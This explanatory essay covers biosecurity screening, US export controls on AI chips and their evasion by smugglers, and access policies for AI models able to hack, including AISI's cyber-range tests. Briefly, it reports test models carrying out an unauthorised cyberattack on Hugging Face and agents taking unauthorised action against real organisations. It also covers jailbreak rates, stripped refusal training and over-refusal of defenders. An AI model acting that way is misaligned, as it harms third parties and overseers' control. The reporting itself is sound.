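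The main argument against relying on defence alone is that it is slow. Companies developed the first Covid-19 vaccines extraordinarily fast, in less than a year, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies. The IFP essay accepts that vaccines and protective equipment are the long-term solution and presents screening as a way to buy time until they are ready. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary engineer at MIT, thinks that vaccines would fail against an adversary who could keep producing new variants, though some biologists doubt that an engineered pathogen could do catastrophic harm. Noahpinion's December 2026 essay *AI biosecurity* quotes Esvelt and adds that a human body, unlike a computer program, can't be made nearly impregnable by patching. It concludes that people must also work to prevent biological weapons from being made, because stronger defences are not enough.

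That conclusion seems right for the next several years, because cheap screening is available now and clean air in most public buildings is not. It is weaker over a longer period, since benchtop machines and better AI models will probably make screening less reliable, while every lamp and vaccine factory adds to the defences. Sentinel Bio, one of screening's main funders, already allows for this. Monrad and colleagues write that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

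## US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers than synthetic DNA. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of them. Since October 2022 the United States has used supply bottlenecks like this one to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. On paper, the US controls meet all three conditions for central control. Every large AI developer needs the chips, few companies can make them, and officials know which country they want to stop from getting them.

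### The supply chain

Training an AI model mostly means multiplying huge tables of numbers, and AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 90%. Nvidia has no chip factories and sends its designs to TSMC for manufacture. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made with 10-nanometre or newer processes (smaller numbers denote newer processes).

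TSMC relies in turn on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. Firms such as Super Micro in California build the finished chips into servers, and data centres link thousands of them together. American export law covers many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can also forbid TSMC to make advanced chips for a Chinese customer.

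Sastry and colleagues argued in February 2024 that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them from particular buyers, whereas people can copy data, algorithms and trained models much as they copied encryption software. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, and only a few companies supply them. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledged that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

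The point about detection applies better to data centres than to chips in transit. Smugglers usually move chips before installation, when a crate holding a server worth half a million dollars looks like any other crate.

### How the rules changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. In October 2022 it began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the threshold. A year later BIS tightened the threshold to cover them, and extended the rules to more countries, including some in the Middle East, and to the foreign operations of Chinese companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

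In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally replace the rule for another 18 months. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

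US policy on sales to China itself also changed direction. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 threshold, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. The Commerce Department began requiring a licence for H20 sales in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of the chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a 25% fee for the US government.

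The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. A company could send China at most half as many of a given chip as it had sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export, and the buyer had to screen its remote users. The H200 was still well beyond what Chinese factories could make, so officials were not under the pressure they had faced in the 1990s, when they raised the export threshold for computers because ordinary machines kept overtaking it.

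### How many chips smugglers have moved

The research organisation Epoch AI thinks there has been a great deal of chip smuggling, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of it. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route.

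At the exporting end, Epoch added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had gone missing from the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted these cases because some allegations may be false and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Finally, it scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion, is that investigators detect about a quarter of diversion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80%.

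To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, where selling the chips is legal, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,500 chips each would sell 112,500 a year. Epoch thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which would bring the total in this example to about 137,000. The estimate is very uncertain because a single seller might plausibly handle anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

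| Epoch AI's estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From chips diverted abroad | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The range for China is from about a fifth to more than half.

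Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the first calculation: the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went there. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are somewhat lower but well within Epoch's range. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would provide, since ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch borrowed its method for counting sellers.

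Documents show that the trade exists but record little of it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found government documents in which Chinese universities and research institutes had recorded buying 56 restricted chips, so they apparently saw little need to hide the purchases.

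### The Super Micro servers

The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of a server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors have not named the manufacturer, but it is widely known to be Super Micro.

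According to the indictment, the men worked with brokers who had customers in China. They arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

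Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The company audited the warehouse in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them to the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

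Sun pleaded guilty to four charges in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which denies knowing about the scheme and has dismissed some employees after an internal investigation. *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Alibaba denies receiving them.

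Epoch thinks smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, $510 million worth of servers would bring in an extra $255 million to $510 million, split among everyone on the smuggling route. The people who check on buyers may also gain from a sale. GZERO Media notes that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to local sales staff, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

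An earlier investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, was much smaller. Alan Hsu used a dormant Texas company to buy, or try to buy, $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme came from China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (*U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). Covering Katy News reports that about $50 million worth of chips reached China through Singapore and Malaysia (*Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*). In a related scheme, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and agents seized the goods the next day. Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025, three years after the controls began. The prosecutor called it the first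 conviction in an AI chip diversion case.

### Renting chips and buying them under licence

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally. Until November 2026, the controls covered shipments of chips but generally not remote access to them, so a company in Shanghai could rent time on the newest Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. Epoch's estimate excludes this rented compute.

BIS released a new rule on 16 November 2026 to close the gap, which took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it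 works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

That is far too few to train a leading model in 2026, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, in about five months. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on a slightly restricted version of the H100, and 750 chips would take about that long to supply them. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent several hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres.

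The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule will also make business harder for some friendly countries. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so factories will need a licence to ship these designers' advanced chips unless BIS has already approved the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

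The other legal route was direct sale. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing data showing that the Trump administration had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100 and more memory, so these chips, if all delivered, would have added more compute than Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025.

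About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had started but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

### The enforcers

BIS has few people to enforce American export controls, which cover everything from machine tools to software. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. Some of those agents were temporarily guarding the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees, including semiconductor experts, had left in 18 months. BIS's 2026 budget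 is $235 million, less than a tenth of what the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly spent on servers.

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 290 more agents for 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* says the plan would also raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65. The plan does nothing to reduce the backlog of licence applications, so honest exporters may wait as long as before. In *Mind the Gap*, a commentary from November 2026, Powers says the export control bureau is putting more effort into enforcement and less into talking to industry.

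Penalties imposed by BIS rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and by July 2026 the agency had already doubled the 2025 total. These figures come from testimony to Congress by its head, Jeffrey Kessler, summarised in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Applied Materials alone paid $252 million over shipments of chipmaking equipment. Large fines give big companies a reason to check their customers, but they matter less to a shell company with no assets, like the one in Operation Gatekeeper.

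Enforcement can also be slow. The Commerce Department says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but BIS did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then, Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had become a national scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several other departments had supported the listing and that the decision was up to Commerce.

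The rules are hard to keep up with. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, then suspended the change six weeks later for a year. In April 2026 it postponed a deadline for chip designers four days before it was due (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Reuters compares the rules to the American tax code because both are complex and constantly revised. Frequent changes are partly unavoidable when companies design products around each threshold, but the reversals over the H20 and the worldwide licence rule were political choices. Those reversals also gave buyers a reason to stock up while they could.

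### Checking where a chip is

Enforcing the controls would take far fewer inspectors if chips had a built-in way to prove where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks for advanced chips and require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, which estimates a chip's distance by timing its replies. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both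 ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, but a smuggler cannot reduce the minimum time a signal needs to travel through the fibre.

Such a check would have exposed the dummy servers immediately, because they contained no working chips to sign a reply. It would be less useful once a smuggler had taken a chip off the network, because a chip also stops replying when its machine breaks or its owner stores it. An attacker might also extract a chip's secret key and use it to reply from another computer near the landmark. A chip that stayed in Malaysia would also pass the check no matter who rented it.

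Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country a chip is operating in. The software is optional, and Nvidia opposes compulsory location checks. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that US authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, but a tracker in the packaging is easier to remove than a function built into the chip. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed it. Some treaty proposals would extend similar tracking to every advanced chip in the world.

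### Chinese chips and models

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. In December 2025, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's. It found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projected that the gap would reach seventeen times by late 2027. It also estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. McGuire was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but his forecasts assumed that Huawei's output would be well above most published estimates.

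Two bottlenecks in the supply chain explain most of the shortage. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, was still using a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025, but could get only enough memory for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

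The controls on chip fabrication had also been evaded. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, so Huawei's 2025 sales may be a poor measure of what Chinese factories can make.

Smuggling probably supplied more compute in 2025 than Huawei did. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip performed about 60% as well as an H100. If Huawei made 400,000 of them that year, at the high end of public estimates, they would match the performance of about 240,000 H100s. Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled in the same year is 480,000.

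The gap between American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap between the two countries' chips. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best publicly released American models, though American companies also had stronger unreleased ones. Epoch's figures imply that China had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders with so little compute, limits on chips may do more to reduce how much AI China can run, and how many people it can serve, than to hold back its best model.

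Distillation is one reason the gap can stay small. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers. The student benefits from expensive training that someone else paid for. DeepSeek reported a direct comparison in January 2025. A mid-sized model trained by trial and error scored 47% on a mathematics competition. The same model trained instead on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model scored 73%, with far less computing.

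The same technique works when the teacher is an American model, and American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of using it this way on a large scale. It only partly substitutes for chips, because a developer still needs them to train the student and to run it for millions of users. A student that only copies also tends to stay behind its teacher, so distillation helps a country follow closely more than it helps it lead.

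### Do the controls hold China back or build up a rival?

Supporters of the controls can accept Epoch's estimate and still argue that the controls work. Smugglers charge high prices, and their customers cannot rely on regular deliveries or the manufacturer's support. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. American cloud companies were then investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a difference McGuire attributes mainly to the shortage of chips. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have openly bought the chips they now smuggle, and probably several times more.

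Nvidia and other critics reply that denying China American chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market. A Chinese company that can't count on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei can spend the revenue on developing better ones. Huawei moved into chipmaking after American restrictions had cut it off from much foreign technology (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). There is a small precedent in India, where engineers built the Param 8600 after restrictions on American supercomputers.

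This argument is weaker because selling chips does not reliably keep China dependent on them. China restricted the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale again, which suggests that China wants its own chip industry whatever the United States decides. McGuire interprets the restriction as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Either way, the Chinese government had decided to reduce its dependence on foreign chips before 2022, and it had already seen the danger when the United States cut off Huawei in 2019 and 2020. The later controls probably strengthened that decision and brought Huawei more customers.

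The critics also treat controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools as one policy. Refusing to sell chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while refusing to sell tools limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. Chip controls are much riskier without tool controls, which have had large gaps. Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs* summarises a congressional investigation which found that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Much of it can make only older kinds of chip. But Dutch and Japanese rules differed from American ones, as CoCom members' rules had differed from each other, so foreign toolmakers could sell to some Chinese firms that American companies had to refuse.

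The Match Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government would have a lot to lose by agreeing. On the evidence so far, the controls have given the United States a large lead in the quantity of compute and a small lead in the quality of models, though they have also moderately encouraged Huawei. That balance could change quickly if SMIC learned to make large numbers of chips with newer processes, because China could then make for itself what the United States was withholding.

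## AI models that can be copied: restricted access, open weights and shared defence

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with enough chips can run. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet (a closed model), or publish them for anyone to download, run and alter (an open-weight model). Chip controls limit how much AI a country can train and run, but people can copy a published model across borders as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s.

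The choice is hardest for models that can find and exploit software flaws, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something the owner never intended. Defenders want the same flaw-finding ability as criminals and spies, because a software maker that learns of a flaw in time can fix it with a patch. Developers can't easily leave that ability out of a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, thinks it increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

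### What a developer controls while it hosts a model

A developer that hosts its model can choose its customers, monitor what they do, close their accounts, repair its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can then share copies, run them on private machines that nobody else can monitor, and often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

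Private copies also make open-weight models useful. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patients' data to an outside company, and the developer can't later change or discontinue the hospital's copy. Researchers need access to weights for some safety work, including some of AISI's.

Hosting a model doesn't prevent all misuse. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts in its tests to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so the company also has to notice people who keep trying and close their accounts. A thief who copied the weights would escape all of these checks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened Astra's isolation and encrypted its checkpoints, which are saved copies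 of the weights.

The holder of a dangerous model can also cause harm by accident. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, without human direction, according to Fortune (2026). AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Restricting access reduces how many people can misuse a model but does less to prevent such accidents.

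### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's access rules

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, instead of releasing it to the public, gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start", and the programme's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the programme began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations.

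Giving access to only a few organisations at first makes sense because a handful of them maintain the browsers, operating systems and cloud services that most others use. One repair by Google or Microsoft can protect hundreds of millions of people. But it also lets a private company decide who gets protected first. In April the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to Mythos Preview, while CISA, the agency that helps defend American civilian networks, did not. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* adds that the White House was still negotiating for wider access.

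OpenAI put more emphasis on checking who its users were. It set out this approach in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, it extended the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, as described in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). They could use a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

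The shift responds to the difficulty of telling defenders from attackers. A request to test a network for weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from the network's owner or an attacker, so a model that refuses every suspicious request also obstructs defenders. By August many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Checking identities helps, but it takes time and tends to favour large organisations with security teams over, say, a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

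OpenAI then delayed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported it would. OpenAI's access scheme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Users need the higher one, Daybreak Red, for the company's specialised hacking models, and separate approval for the newest of them.

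In September, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, describes the two as the same model with different safeguards.

### What the newest closed models can do

AISI measures hacking ability partly by having models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has known weaknesses and nobody defends it. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

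AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with several layers of modern protection and no deliberate way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target part of the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models did original security research during the runs, forming hypotheses and building their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

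AISI's test on Zero Energy differed from an attack on a real company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the older model had the same advantages and still failed, so the improvement between models is real. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware. It reports that success on "hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

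Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests the same month. That hardly affected access, because both companies kept their weights private. Restriction can work only until a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, and the leading publishers of weights are Chinese companies that are not subject to American or British rules.

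In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For each open model, it found an older closed model that performed similarly and counted the months between their releases. Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, together tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The table combines their results on The Last Ones.

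| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed, restricted access | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 |
| Best American models tested by July | | Closed | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 did five months earlier, and it completed the whole network once in ten attempts. It was further behind the best models on the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for about 20, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

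A lag of a few months matters because the leaders are improving quickly. AISI measures tasks by how long they take human experts. In February, it estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks about 35 to 55% as long as the leader's.

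Distillation, among other things, helps trailing developers keep up, and their models are often much cheaper. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The NCSC estimates that open models are currently 4 to 6 months behind closed ones, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so a comparable open model could appear as early as January 2027. AISI is less sure that followers will reproduce the large jumps of 2026 so quickly. Its July estimate compared open models with closed models released before Mythos.

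### Removing hacking material from an open model

A developer could in principle publish a model that is good at everything except hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. Moonshot removed hacking material from the text the model learned from and the exercises used in later training, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

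The filtering roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved four in five tasks. Finding a flaw mostly requires reading code carefully and working out how it can go wrong, and good programmers use the same skill to fix code. A developer can remove the word "exploit" from all the training text without removing that skill. Filtering may work better for biology. In October, AISI found it effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though the protection did not necessarily last after further training.

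Moonshot said that it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rule is useful if other developers follow it, but it still allows them to publish weights that match what closed models can already do. In October, China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that help find flaws. The draft rules could affect future releases of open models, depending on how officials interpret them.

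### Many defenders and fast patching

Most software is already repaired in a distributed way. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maintainers privately, and the maintainers write a patch and publish it with a description of the flaw. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch itself. No authority decides who may look for flaws, and AI lets many more people do so. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that a British official has made a similar point about closed models, which the government is using to find flaws in much less time than the weeks or months it would once have taken.

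Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can try to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. It now advises organisations to install urgent patches within hours.

The best recent evidence that ordinary defences work comes from AI-assisted attacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers had combined automated hacking tools, many designed for legitimate security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It thinks good practice would have prevented nearly everything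 it had seen (Johnson 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect. The measures recommended in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* include keeping a list of every system exposed to the internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting false data that only an intruder would touch.

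The NCSC's experience is weaker support for relying on defence alone than it seems. The attackers mostly used cheap models, so it is little evidence of how the same defences would hold up against many people with a model like Astra. Few attackers have had such a model, partly because access is restricted.

The agency's annual totals also don't show whether AI has made the problem worse. It received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it classed 204 as nationally significant, according to HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says*. The agency may have counted differently in the two years, and the later period ended just before the rise it noticed in September.

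By mid-November 2026 researchers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with at most 700 of those recorded in 2025.

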